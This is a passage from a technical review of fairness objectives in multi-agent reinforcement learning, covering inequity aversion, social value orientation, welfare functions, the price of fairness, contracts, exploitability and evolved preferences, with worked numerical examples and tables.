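All agents learned independently with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The researchers ran each experiment ten times. In Coins with unequal pay, selfish agents took coins of both colours and their average return fell to zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the high-paid agent. Social value orientation (SVO) with a target of 45° helped only slightly. Asymmetry may not be the main reason, since SVO also did worse than inequity aversion in the symmetric version of Coins.

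In Harvest with unequal rewards per apple, low-reward agents trained with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalties for falling behind. With their envy weight of 3, if the low-reward agents have smoothed rewards of 1 and the high-reward agents 3, each low-reward agent loses 3 × (5 × 2)/9 = 3.33 at every step, while an apple gives it only 0.5. Eating an apple would still improve the agent's total reward, because it also narrows the gap, so the agents probably stopped because the large penalties made the benefit of eating hard to learn.

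With SVO, the two types used their beams equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time out of the game. The researchers conclude that low-paid agents were targeting the high-paid ones. A low-paid agent earns less than the others' average, so its reward angle is above 45°, and removing a high-paid agent brings that angle closer to its target value.

A milder problem arose when agents had unequal beams. Inequity aversion improved returns and reduced conflict compared with selfish training, but it widened the differences between the two types of agent.

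### Three repairs

Demir and colleagues change both methods in three ways.

1. **Rescaling.** Agents compare rescaled versions of their smoothed rewards, $$\tilde e_i = \frac{e_i - m_i}{M_i - m_i},$$ where $e_i$ is agent $i$'s current smoothed reward, and $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the lowest and highest it has had so far.
2. **Agent-specific weights.** A factor $\phi_i$ multiplies agent $i$'s envy and guilt weights, or its SVO penalty. Agents with an advantage get a larger factor.
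3. **Local estimates.** An agent learns the current scores of the agents it can see. For any other agent, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent in view. If A sees B at step 100, and B last saw C at step 90, A uses B's ten-step-old score for C.

In Coins with unequal pay, both agents trained with the repaired inequity aversion learned to collect only their own coins. Repaired SVO also raised returns, as agents mostly took their own coins. In Harvest, both types of agent now cooperated actively under inequity aversion, and the low-paid agents trained with SVO no longer singled out the high-paid ones. The repaired methods also sped up cooperation in Coins with the spawn-biased agent and reduced the differences between agents with wide and standard beams.

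These experiments test the three repairs only in combination. Local estimates cannot explain the improvement in Coins, because each agent sees the whole board, but the improvement could come from rescaling, the new weights or both. In Harvest, the local estimates stayed fairly recent, but the method was not compared with a version that had the other two repairs and full information. The agents also still need others nearby to disclose their scores.

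### What the range and the weights measure

Rescaling is meant to account for an agent's potential, but the formula uses the range of rewards the agent has actually received. Suppose stronger agents have kept one agent away from the apples, so its smoothed reward has never been above 1, while another's has reached 10. If they now have 1 and 5, their rescaled scores are 1 and 0.5, and the deprived agent gets a guilt penalty for being ahead. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled quickly during training, but a stable range can still be a poor estimate of what an agent could earn. An agent's range also depends on behaviour. The spawn-biased agent had a larger range than its partner, which the researchers attribute to its thefts provoking thefts in return.

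The researchers set the weights by hand, at values from 1 to 13.5. One purpose of these weights may be to offset the rescaling, which shrinks the gaps between agents but leaves each agent's own reward unchanged. In the prison example, exploiting a cooperator saves an agent a year in prison and creates a rescaled lead of 1, so β must be at least 1 to deter it. If the formula also rescaled the agent's own reward, a β of 1/3 would be enough.

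Demir and colleagues say that an agent should have a higher weight if it has an advantage or if its actions have a larger effect, but these criteria conflict in Coins. The low-paid agent does three times as much damage with each theft, yet under inequity aversion its weight is 4 and the high-paid agent's is 12. The spawn-biased agent has a weight of 8, while its standard partner, which does better among selfish agents, has 13.5. In both cases, the agent with the advantage has the higher weight. The researchers suggest that future agents could learn the weights during training, but the designer would still have to decide what the weights should reflect.

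### Comparing utility between agents

Rescaling also assumes that every agent's full range of rewards is worth the same. In the prison example, six years for the repeat offender count the same as one year for the first offender. This makes sense for detecting defection, since both scores come from mutual cooperation, but it makes less sense for measuring how well off the prisoners are, because it ignores the five-year difference between their sentences.

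Economists call this problem the interpersonal comparison of utility. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a practical reason for rescaling, which is that an agent reporting extremely high utilities could otherwise receive everything. But *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that observing people's choices does not reveal the right scale. The same is true of learning agents, since multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten leaves its best policy unchanged. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that if preferences differ too much, no choice of scales gives them a common unit.

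Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, explain how the comparisons a designer accepts limit the choice of welfare function. They require that the group prefer any outcome that every agent prefers, and that its ranking of two outcomes depend only on the agents' returns in those two. Their results, stated in terms of returns instead of costs, are as follows.

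| What the designer can compare across agents | Permitted welfare function |
|---|---|
| Who is better off, but not by how much | The lowest return |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | A weighted sum |
| Both levels and gains | The mean plus a term for inequality, such as the Gini function |
| Neither | None, unless the designer fixes a benchmark outcome; then the product of gains over it |

Rescaling one agent's rewards can change which policy gives more equal returns, even if no agent behaves differently. For example, two agents might have returns of (6, 11) under policy X and (8, 8) under policy Y. If the designer doubles the first agent's rewards, the returns become (12, 11) and (16, 8), so X replaces Y as the more equal policy.

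| Welfare function | Original X, Y | Choice | Rescaled X, Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17, 16 | X | 23, 24 | Y |
| Lowest return | 6, 8 | Y | 11, 8 | X |
| Gini function (2/3, 1/3) | 7.67, 8 | Y | 11.33, 10.67 | X |
| Product | 66, 64 | X | 132, 128 | X |

Only maximizing the product gives the same choice both times. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, calls this property scale independence. But the result still depends on each agent's zero point. Rescaling by an agent's range moves the zero point as well as changing the scale, so it can change which choice maximizes the product too.

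### Choosing the reference points

Rescaling by each agent's range closely resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from bargaining theory. The rule calls for an efficient outcome that gives every agent the same fraction of the distance between its fallback and its best case. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, apply the rule to households whose solar panels together produce more power than the local grid can take. They show that several existing schemes for limiting output use this rule with different reference points.

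Suppose household A can generate 10 kilowatts and household B can generate 4. Each uses 2, and the grid can take net exports of 4, so together they may generate up to 8.

| Fallback | Best case | A generates | B generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Its full capacity | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Its own consumption | Its full capacity | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Its own consumption | Its own consumption plus a standard export allowance | 4 | 4 |
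| Its full capacity minus a standard cut | Its full capacity | 7 | 1 |

The rule is the same in every row, but B's output varies from 1 to 4. In the last row, B generates less than it uses. Matt and colleagues regard the reference points as policy choices that the grid operator has to defend. The same kind of choice is less visible in Demir and colleagues' rescaling, which takes its reference points from whatever each agent experienced in training.

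The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has an advantage over the product if agents can improve their own prospects. If more outcomes become possible, raising one household's best case and leaving the others' unchanged, that household never loses under this rule. It can lose under the product, which could discourage it from investing in better panels.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes another way to set a common scale. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber propose scaling people's utilities so that an extra unit of income is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. This bases the scale on need instead of on the best a person could have, but agents in Coins or Harvest have no obvious poverty line.

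### Matching work to skill

Some tasks have a shared reward, so fairness concerns who does the work. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, simulate an emergency department in which three agents perform steps such as chest compressions and rescue breaths. They argue that an equal division of work may give tasks to agents who are bad at them, while assigning each task to the best agent may exhaust that agent. Their penalty combines the two concerns:

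$$D = w\,G + (1-w)\left(1 - \frac{\text{total skill of the agents who did the subtasks}}{\text{total skill of the best agent for each}}\right).$$

Here $G$ is the Gini coefficient of the number of subtasks per agent, and $w$ is the weight on equal workloads. The team's reward falls by $D$ times a penalty strength.

Suppose an expert agent has a skill of 1, two other agents have a skill of 0.5, and there are six subtasks. If the expert does all six, $G$ is 0.67 and the skill mismatch is 0. If each agent does two, $G$ is 0 and the mismatch is 0.33. The formula favours equal workloads when $w$ is above 1/3 and giving the expert all six subtasks when $w$ is below 1/3.

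Ekpo and colleagues compared this penalty with one that they say depends on workload alone, and with Jiang and Lu's Fair-Efficient Network (FEN). The table gives average success rates over four training runs.

| Team | Penalty strength | "Workload only" | Skill-aligned ($w$ = 0.7) | FEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised skills | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Specialised skills | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
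| Specialised skills | 4 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Equal skills | 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The skill-aligned penalty performed best only in the team with equal skills. Agents in such a team are equally good at each subtask, so the mismatch is always zero and cannot explain the improvement. FEN, which does not take skill into account, performed best with specialised agents under a strong penalty. However, its standard deviation of 0.44 suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed almost completely.

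Ekpo and colleagues' label "workload only" for $w = 0$ is also doubtful, because setting $w = 0$ in their formula removes the workload term and leaves only skill. In a separate test, the success rate was 0.13 at $w = 0.7$, compared with 0.06 at $w = 0$ and 0.05 at $w = 1$. This is some evidence for combining skill and workload, though FEN reached 0.15 in the same test.

### Judging agents by their effect on the environment

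An agent's reward may also poorly reflect its contribution. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans and one that only eats can end up with the same number of apples. In *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023) therefore compare an agent's reward with the other agents' smoothed rewards, each multiplied by that other agent's impact. To estimate the impact, a neural network predicts the first agent's surroundings with and without the other agent present at the previous step. The impact is the difference between the two predictions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

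Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 6 and compares itself with three others:

| Other agent | Its reward | Its impact | Scaled reward | Effect on the comparing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 8 | 0.25 | 2 | Guilt over a lead of 4 |
| Contributor | 8 | 1 | 8 | Envy over a gap of 2 |
| Unpaid cleaner | 0 | 1 | 0 | Guilt over a lead of 6 |

The agent feels guilty towards a free rider who earns more than it does, and envies a contributor with the same reward. This is the opposite of rewarding agents for what they contribute. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi defend it as social responsibility, which they say an agent should feel most strongly towards those who did least to bring about the current state. But the formula multiplies reward by impact, so a cleaner who earns nothing gets no credit. Impact also measures the size of a change and not its value, so an agent could score highly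 by stripping a patch of apples.

The method raised total reward. With guilt as the only penalty, groups collected 663 in Cleanup, compared with 484 for selfish agents and 432 for ordinary inequity aversion. In Harvest, the totals were 686, 622 and 495, in the same order. With a different learning algorithm, however, all the methods performed about equally in Harvest. Videos from late in Cleanup training show one agent travelling the length of the river to clean it and picking apples on its way back, while the others stay in the field.

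## Does fairness reduce total reward?

The rules of a game fix the highest total reward that a group can earn. Agents trained on a fair objective may reach that total but cannot exceed it, and if they settle on another outcome for fairness, they will probably earn less. Someone who accepts this argument would train agents on the total alone. If the resulting division looks unfair, payments between the agents can then correct it without reducing the total.

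### Sharing the gains by contract

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, show how selfish agents could arrange such transfers themselves. Their contracts are rules that move reward between agents depending on the state and the agents' actions, with transfers that always sum to zero. One agent proposes a contract before play begins, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still choose any action, but their rewards include the transfers.

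Suppose the players in the example game sign a contract under which a player who defects alone pays the cooperator 2. If the other player cooperates, a player now earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 2. Two selfish players therefore both cooperate and earn a total of 8.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this for Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. If the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy in any state, which rules out equilibria that rest on empty threats.)

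The proof also shows that the proposer keeps the whole gain. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one, so the proposer offers them no more than that. In the example game, each player gets 2 without a contract. With one, the proposer can demand a payment of 2 on signing and end up with 6, while the other player still gets 2. The total doubles, but the equality score falls from 1 to 0.75. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair in some applications.

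A designer who controls the payments could divide the 8 equally, but only if the reward is transferable, like money, and not something like time already spent waiting at a traffic light. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* raises a related objection. If harvesters in Cleanup pass some of their reward to the cleaners, the cleaners still eat no apples, which are what the task rewards. The paper therefore measures fairness by extrinsic reward alone.

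### The price of fairness

Without transfers, fairness has to come from what the agents do, and it may cost some of the total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure this cost for a central decision-maker who divides scarce resources among $n$ agents:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{highest total} - \text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{highest total}}.$$

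They consider two fair rules. One is proportional fairness. The other is a form of maximin that compares the fraction each agent gets of the most it could earn, and breaks ties by raising the next-lowest fraction. The price is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt n - 1}{n} \ \text{ for proportional fairness, and } \ 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for maximin.}$$

These bounds are 8.6 and 11.1 per cent for two agents and 30.6 and 44.4 per cent for five, and both approach 100 per cent as the number of agents grows. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), a manuscript submitted for publication, lowers the proportional bound to 6.7 per cent for two agents, and its formula gives 30.0 per cent for five.

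The maximin bound is exact. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which five users share a network of three links, each with a capacity of 1. Three users need one link each, and the other two need all three links at once.

| Rule | Each one-link user | Each three-link user | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 27% |
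| Maximin | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 44% |

Each unit given to a three-link user takes one unit from each of the other three users, so the group's total falls by two units.

Both bounds assume that the set of possible returns is bounded, closed and convex. Convexity means that if two outcomes are possible, so is any mixture of them, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between them. Suppose instead that a decision-maker must either give one of two agents everything, for a return of 1, or split the resource so that each gets 0.05. Maximin selects the split and loses 90 per cent of the total. Independent learners may face a problem of this kind because they have no shared coin toss with which to coordinate turns.

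The bounds also assume that every agent has the same maximum return. Suppose one agent would earn 100 from the whole of a divisible resource, and each of the other four would earn 1 from it. Proportional fairness gives every agent a fifth of the resource, which reduces the total by 79 per cent, from 100 to 20.8. Rescaled maximin gives the same division. Equalising the returns themselves would leave each agent with about 0.25 and reduce the total by 99 per cent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* proves that this relative loss, the price of fairness, peaks in cases like this one, where one agent's maximum is far above everyone else's.

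In many games, fairness reduces total reward by much less than the bounds allow. In the example game, total reward is highest when returns are equal, so fairness doesn't reduce it at all. In Jiang and Lu's job scheduling task, four agents could share the resource by taking turns, and FEN's agents used it only 6 percentage points less than selfish agents did. Fairness greatly reduces total reward when increasing the returns of poorer agents lowers those of richer agents by much more.

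### Total reward and proportional fairness in Cleanup

The price of fairness compares two optimal outcomes, but learning agents may reach neither. McKee and colleagues' altruists earned 71 per cent less in Cleanup than mixed populations with a lower average angle. Christoffersen and colleagues report that in games such as Cleanup and Harvest, selfish agents with contracts came close to, or beat, a single controller trained to maximise total reward. Where the agents beat the controller, it had not found the best policy, because no agents can earn more in total than an optimal controller.

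In their paper on altruism, Xu and colleagues compared the two objectives by training seven agents in Cleanup to maximise the sum of everyone's returns and another seven to maximise the sum of the logarithms of those returns. Both groups used MAPPO, but the second used the fair advantage in place of the usual one. Each agent had its own networks, saw an 11-by-11 window and started at a random position. The researchers limited episodes to 100 steps so that starting near the apples would help. Training lasted 300,000 steps.

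| | Total reward | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per episode after training | About 40 | About 120 |
| Agents that learned to harvest | 2 | 7 |
| Gini coefficient | Near 0.8 | Low |

The five agents that did not harvest under total reward either cleaned or did nothing. The two harvesters averaged about 20 apples each, little more than the roughly 17 that each agent ate under proportional fairness. So the fair group's advantage came mainly from having more agents that could harvest.

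Xu and colleagues attribute the result to credit assignment. An agent trained on the total reward learns mostly from rewards that have little to do with its own actions, so it can get stuck in a role that contributes little to the group. The fair gradient reduces this problem by giving less weight to successful agents' advantages.

Suppose a cleaner expects a return of 1 and a harvester expects 20. The cleaner tries picking an apple, which gives it an advantage of 1, and at the same moment bad luck gives the harvester an advantage of −3. The total is −2, so a cleaner trained on total reward learns to avoid picking apples. Proportional fairness divides each advantage by the agent's expected return, so the sum is 1/1 − 3/20 = 0.85, and the cleaner learns to pick more.

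This explanation covers only part of the learning process. If all agents expect the same return, proportional fairness divides every advantage by the same number, and the two objectives favour the same actions. The division can help a group escape unequal roles, but it gives no clearer signal to a group whose returns are already equal. The researchers also did not test the explanation separately from the result.

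Both groups were fully altruistic (κ = 1), the worst setting for fair MAPPO when Xu and colleagues varied κ. They report that sweep only for proportional fairness. Agents that maximised plain returns with κ = 0.7, the best setting in the sweep, would also have had a clearer signal of their own successes, and might have done as well as the fair agents without any preference for equality. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the logarithm.

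The comparison also calls for caution because it covers only one game, in which apples were plentiful, and the training was short. Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup for 10 million steps, more than 30 times as long. There is no proof that fair MAPPO converges, and its designers suggest trying newer algorithms for the total-reward group. Guo and colleagues trained agents on a common reward in the same test suite and got returns of about 970 in Clean Up, so training on the total can succeed there.

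### Conflict-aware gradients

If full altruism makes learning harder, agents could instead pursue their own return and the group's average return together. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* does this without a fairness reward. Its method, FCGrad, changes how each agent combines two gradients, the directions in which a small policy change would most increase each objective. An update works as follows:

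1. The agent estimates its own expected return $V_{\text{ind}}$, the group's average $V_{\text{col}}$, and their gradients $g_{\text{ind}}$ and $g_{\text{col}}$.
2. If the inner product of the gradients is zero or positive, they do not conflict, and the agent follows the weighted sum $(1-b)\,g_{\text{ind}} + b\,g_{\text{col}}$. (The paper writes β for $b$.)
3. If they conflict and the agent's own return is at or below the average, it follows its own gradient minus the part that would lower the average:

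$$g = g_{\text{ind}} - \frac{g_{\text{ind}} \cdot g_{\text{col}}}{\lVert g_{\text{col}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{col}}.$$

4. If they conflict and the agent's own return is above the average, the two gradients swap places in the formula.

For example, let $g_{\text{ind}} = (2, 0)$ and $g_{\text{col}} = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. An agent below the average moves in the direction (1, 1), which raises its own return without changing the average. An agent above the average moves in the direction (0, 1), which raises the average without changing its own return.

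The paper proves that if both objectives are smooth and the step is small enough, an update lowers neither. It also proves that the gap between an agent's return and the average shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring while there is a gap and step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. If this holds for every agent, they all end up with the same return.

The first guarantee covers only one agent's update at a time. With two agents, a step that raises one agent's return and leaves the average unchanged must lower the other's return by the same amount. Some agents can therefore lose when all of them learn at once, although the paper suggests that everyone improves. The paper acknowledges that conflicts may stop recurring in practice, and a gap could then remain.

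The experiments used three games, with four training runs for each method. In Unfair Coins, 15 of 16 coins are green, so the green agent has far more to collect than the red one. In four-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest, two agents always start near the apples and two start farther away. The table gives equality scores calculated from the paper's Gini coefficients.

| Training | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
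|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Own return | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| FCGrad | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad's average return was comparable to that of agents trained to maximise the average, and its worst-off agent had a higher return than the worst-off agent under any other method. When agents were trained to maximise the average, one monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. In Harvest, FCGrad had both the highest average return and the highest minimum return.

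In Cleanup, a plain weighted sum of the gradients produced almost as much equality as FCGrad, so mixing the two objectives may account for much of the gain. Both methods used $b$ = 0.7 there. With four agents, this means each agent gives every other agent 37 per cent of the weight it gives itself. That corresponds to a κ of 0.37, whereas 0.7 worked best for Xu and colleagues.

Unfair Coins is different because equality reduces the total reward. The rewards and penalties are the same as in the original Coins. If both agents take only their own coins, the pair earns 1 per coin, and the green agent gets 15 times as much as the red one. For equal returns, the red agent has to take about 23 per cent of the green coins. Each agent then averages 0.28 per coin, and the pair's total falls by 44 per cent, to 0.56. Under proportional fairness, the total would fall by 25 per cent instead. FCGrad's two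 agents earned almost identical returns, so they gave up roughly 40 per cent or more of what they could have earned per coin.

### Levelling down

In Unfair Coins, the red agent gains what it takes, but some fairness terms also reward agents for making others poorer when nobody gains. Philosophers call this levelling down. A group with returns of 9 and 1 could become equal by destroying 8 of the richer agent's reward. Choosing returns of 4 and 4 over 9 and 1 also lowers the total, but the poorer agent gains 3.

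Whether an agent has a reason to level down depends on the formula.

| Objective | Can destroying reward raise it? |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Yes, through envy or a large enough guilt penalty |
| Social value orientation, angle form | Yes, if the ratio of rewards moves towards the target |
| Social value orientation, linear form | No, for angles from 0° to 90° |
| Fair-efficient reward | Yes, if the agent gets close enough to the average |
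| Proportional fairness, Gini function | No |
| Maximin | No, but it may stay the same |

With two agents, an envious agent that is behind gains from giving up 1 unit of its own reward if doing so destroys more than $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ units of the other's, or 2 units at α = 1. This is why envious agents in Harvest used fines that consumed much of the group's gains.

If β is above 1, guilt gives an agent a reason to waste its own reward. With smoothed rewards, a β of only 0.05 can have the same effect, because it acts like 1.25 when γλ is 0.96. An agent that stays ahead of all the others would then do better to leave an apple alone, even if nobody else ever ate it.

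The angle form has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent with a target of 45° has a reward of 2 and the others average 6. Its reward angle is 71.6°, which is 26.6° from its target. If it destroys 4 units of every other agent's reward, the penalty disappears. The linear form gives positive weight to everyone's reward at angles between 0° and 90°, so destroying their reward lowers the agent's shaped reward.

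The welfare functions in the table avoid the problem because they satisfy the efficiency axiom, at least in the weak sense that maximin does. Maximin gives the richer agents' surplus no value, so an agent has no reason to destroy or protect it. Both fair rules that Bertsimas and colleagues consider select Pareto-efficient outcomes, so the price of fairness in their analysis never includes deliberate waste.

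A high equality score and a low total do not by themselves show that agents have levelled down. In the FCGrad experiments, inequity-averse agents had very equal returns in Harvest but performed poorly. Selfish agents also performed poorly there, and the paper attributes both results to relying too heavily on individual rewards. If all agents overharvest, they can end up with equally low returns without any of them trying to reduce inequality.

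### The best possible total and the total that learning reaches

The claim that fairness lowers the best possible total concerns the game and the fair rule. The claim that fairness lowers the total that agents actually earn also depends on how well they learn. Let $p$ be the price of fairness. Suppose that agents trained on the total reach a share $a$ of the highest total, and that agents trained on the fair objective reach a share $f$ of the total under the fair rule. The fair group then earns more if

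$$f\,(1-p) > a.$$

For five agents, the price of proportional fairness is at most 30.6 per cent. Even at that price, a fair group that learned perfectly would earn more than a group trained on total reward whenever the second group reached less than 69 per cent of the highest possible total. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the fair group collected 120 apples, so the maximum was at least 120, and the agents trained on the total reached at most a third of it. This large failure of learning is compatible with any price of fairness in that game.

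Better algorithms could raise $a$ and remove the fair group's advantage, but they would not change $p$. In Unfair Coins, agents that learned perfectly would still lose 44 per cent of the total reward by making their returns equal.

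## Can selfish agents exploit fair ones?

A designer who trains every agent in a group can give them all the same fair objective. But a self-driving car shares the road with other companies' cars, which may have no fairness term and could benefit from its fairness while it does worse. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) raises this objection to most methods that give agents preferences about others' rewards, arguing that they make the setting more cooperative without making cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested agent.

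### Measuring exploitability

Researchers can test whether a fair agent is exploitable by pairing it with a selfish partner, trained only on extrinsic reward, and comparing both agents' returns with those of two selfish agents paired together. Lerer and Peysakhovich define an agent's safety as its return against a selfish partner minus a selfish agent's return against the same partner. A safety of zero means the agent does as well as a selfish agent would.

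In Coins, agents trained on the summed reward had a safety of −58. The reported averages imply that a cooperative agent paired with a selfish one scored about −56 and its partner about 109, while two selfish agents scored about 2 each. For two players, the summed reward is the same as linear social value orientation (SVO) at 45°, apart from scale. An agent with this objective has no reason to retaliate, because taking a partner's coin always lowers the pair's total by 1.

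In a harder test, the selfish partner learns while the other agent's policy stays fixed. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this test in the game Coins, and the selfish agent learned to exploit a cooperator.

Fairness rewards differ in how they respond to a partner that is certain to defect. In the example game, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent | Response to a known defector | Agent's payoff | Defector's payoff |
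|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects | 2 | 2 |
| Inequity-averse, any α and β | Defects | 2 | 2 |
| Linear SVO above 18.4° | Cooperates | 1 | 5 |
| Logarithms of payoffs, κ between 0.16 and 0.76 | Defects | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithms of payoffs, κ above 0.76 | Cooperates | 1 | 5 |

Against a defector, the inequity-averse agent's reward is 1 − 4α if it cooperates and 2 if it defects, so it never prefers to cooperate. The agent that uses logarithms copies its partner's move only for middle values of κ, and adding a constant to every payoff shifts that range. If every payoff were 10 higher, an agent with κ = 0.7 would cooperate with defectors too.

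These responses assume that the agent knows what its partner will do. If it meets strangers and both move at once, it has to rely on how often strangers cooperate, and it cooperates with all of them when that rate is above a threshold. For β = 0.5, the thresholds found earlier were one-half without envy and five-sixths with α = 1. For an agent that uses logarithms with κ = 0.5, the threshold is one-third. Above its threshold, a fair agent gives up 5 to an occasional defector it cannot recognise, even though it might be safe against a known one.

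### Guilt and envy among selfish agents

The table suggests that guilty agents should be hard to exploit, but Hughes and colleagues call theirs "quite exploitable", citing the need for most of the group to be guilty in Cleanup.

One likely reason is that Cleanup gives agents different incentives from the example game. If nobody else cleans, an agent may do better to clean the river itself than to wait for apples that never grow. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) provides evidence for this from a related game with groups of five language-model agents, some prompted to cooperate and the others to pursue only their own score. A lone cooperator earned more than each agent did when all five defected. A selfish agent can therefore gain by waiting for someone else to clean. This depends on the rules, because in Guo and colleagues' version apples need at least three cleaners, so a lone cleaner would gain nothing.

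The guilt term also does not protect a cleaner when free riders eat the apples. The cleaner can see their smoothed rewards, which reflect how much each agent has eaten but not whether it has cleaned. An agent that learns by trial and error may also need many episodes to discover that its cleaning mainly benefits others. Hughes and colleagues list learning from outcomes instead of predictions as a separate weakness, mainly in highly random games.

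But a mixed group could also fail because its guilty agents stop cleaning. Once the selfish agents are ahead, a guilty agent's guilt penalty is zero, so it has the same incentives as a selfish one. The group's return would be low in either case, but the guilty agents would be exploited only if they kept cleaning while the selfish agents free-rode. To distinguish the two cases, an experiment would have to compare the returns of guilty and selfish agents in the same group.

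Envious agents can resist free riders by fining them, which is why one envious agent was enough to improve Harvest. But fining wastes reward, and the envious agent loses 1 reward for each fine it issues. A selfish agent that harvests just slowly enough to avoid fines also benefits from the regrown apples, without having to fine anyone.

### Do fair preferences survive selection?

If developers keep copying the agents that earn the most extrinsic reward, fair agents will become rarer unless they earn at least as much as selfish ones. Economists study the same problem in people using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and others developed. In this approach, people act on their preferences, and the preferences that lead to higher material payoffs spread.

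The result can depend on whether others can see an agent's preferences. Suppose the players in the example game move in turn, and the first mover is selfish. A second mover with β above 0.25 cooperates if the first mover does, while a selfish second mover always defects. If the first mover can tell the two types apart, it cooperates only with the fair type. Otherwise, it cooperates with everyone as long as more than a third of second movers are fair.

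| What the first mover knows | Fair second mover earns | Selfish second mover earns |
|---|---|---|
| The second mover's preferences | 4 | 2 |
| Only that more than a third are fair | 4 | 5 |
| Only that fewer than a third are fair | 2 | 2 |

Visible fairness benefits second movers because it persuades first movers to cooperate. When preferences are hidden, selfish second movers earn more than fair ones and spread until fewer than a third of second movers are fair. First movers then stop cooperating. Some fair agents may remain, but they no longer produce any cooperation. Visibility helps only if selfish agents cannot imitate the signs of fairness.

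Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested selection in Cleanup and Harvest with a population of 50 learning agents, five of which played in each episode. Each agent learned its policy from its extrinsic reward plus the output of a small neural network, the reward network. This network took all five players' smoothed rewards as input, so it could come to represent guilt, envy or some other preference. On a slower timescale, copies of the most successful reward networks, with small random changes to their weights, replaced weaker ones.

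In some runs, each agent had its own reward network, whose success depended on that agent's extrinsic return. In others, all five players in an episode shared a network drawn from a separate population, and its success depended on the group's total return. The researchers also compared random groups with groups of similarly cooperative agents. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how much an agent had recently cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its return was below the average.

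| Groups | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Similar cooperativeness | None | No improvement | No improvement |
| Similar cooperativeness | One per agent | High return | High return |
| Random | Shared by all five | High return | High return |

In random groups, individual reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish, as evolutionary theory predicts. Grouping similarly cooperative agents helped because cooperators mostly met other cooperators. This grouping relied on an accurate measure of cooperativeness, which Wang and colleagues note is not normally available in these games. Their measure for Harvest is crude, since an agent that is bad at finding apples counts as cooperative.

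Shared networks did as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand, even in random groups. Equality was very high in Harvest when the networks used smoothed rewards, but lower and less stable in Cleanup. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to evolve to value others' rewards, while Harvest seemed to need a more complex function that also discouraged others from taking too much.

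With shared networks, however, all five players in an episode had the same reward network, so a selfish network could never exploit a fair one in the same group. The experiment shows that cooperative preferences can evolve when selection favours successful groups, but not that they would spread among agents that compete individually.

### False reports of reward

Most fairness rewards also require agents to know what rewards others receive. Wang and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge and suggested studying noise and deception later. If one designer trains all the agents in a simulation, the environment supplies the true rewards. If the agents have different owners, they may have to report their own rewards, and an agent can benefit from reporting them falsely.

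Ivanov and colleagues compare this with an auctioneer who gives an item free to whoever claims to value it most. Bidders would have no reason to tell the truth. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car can choose the car's reward but not what its passengers want.

Which lie is useful depends on the objective that the other agents are trained on.

| Others' objective | Useful lie | Effect |
|---|---|---|
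| Inequity aversion | Report lower rewards | Others feel more guilt and less envy |
| Linear SVO or the plain sum | Multiply all rewards | Others make larger sacrifices |
| Fair-efficient reward | Report lower rewards | Others appear to be above the average |
| Gini function | Report lower rewards | The agent's rank falls and its weight rises |
| Proportional fairness | Subtract a constant from the return | The agent's advantages count for more |

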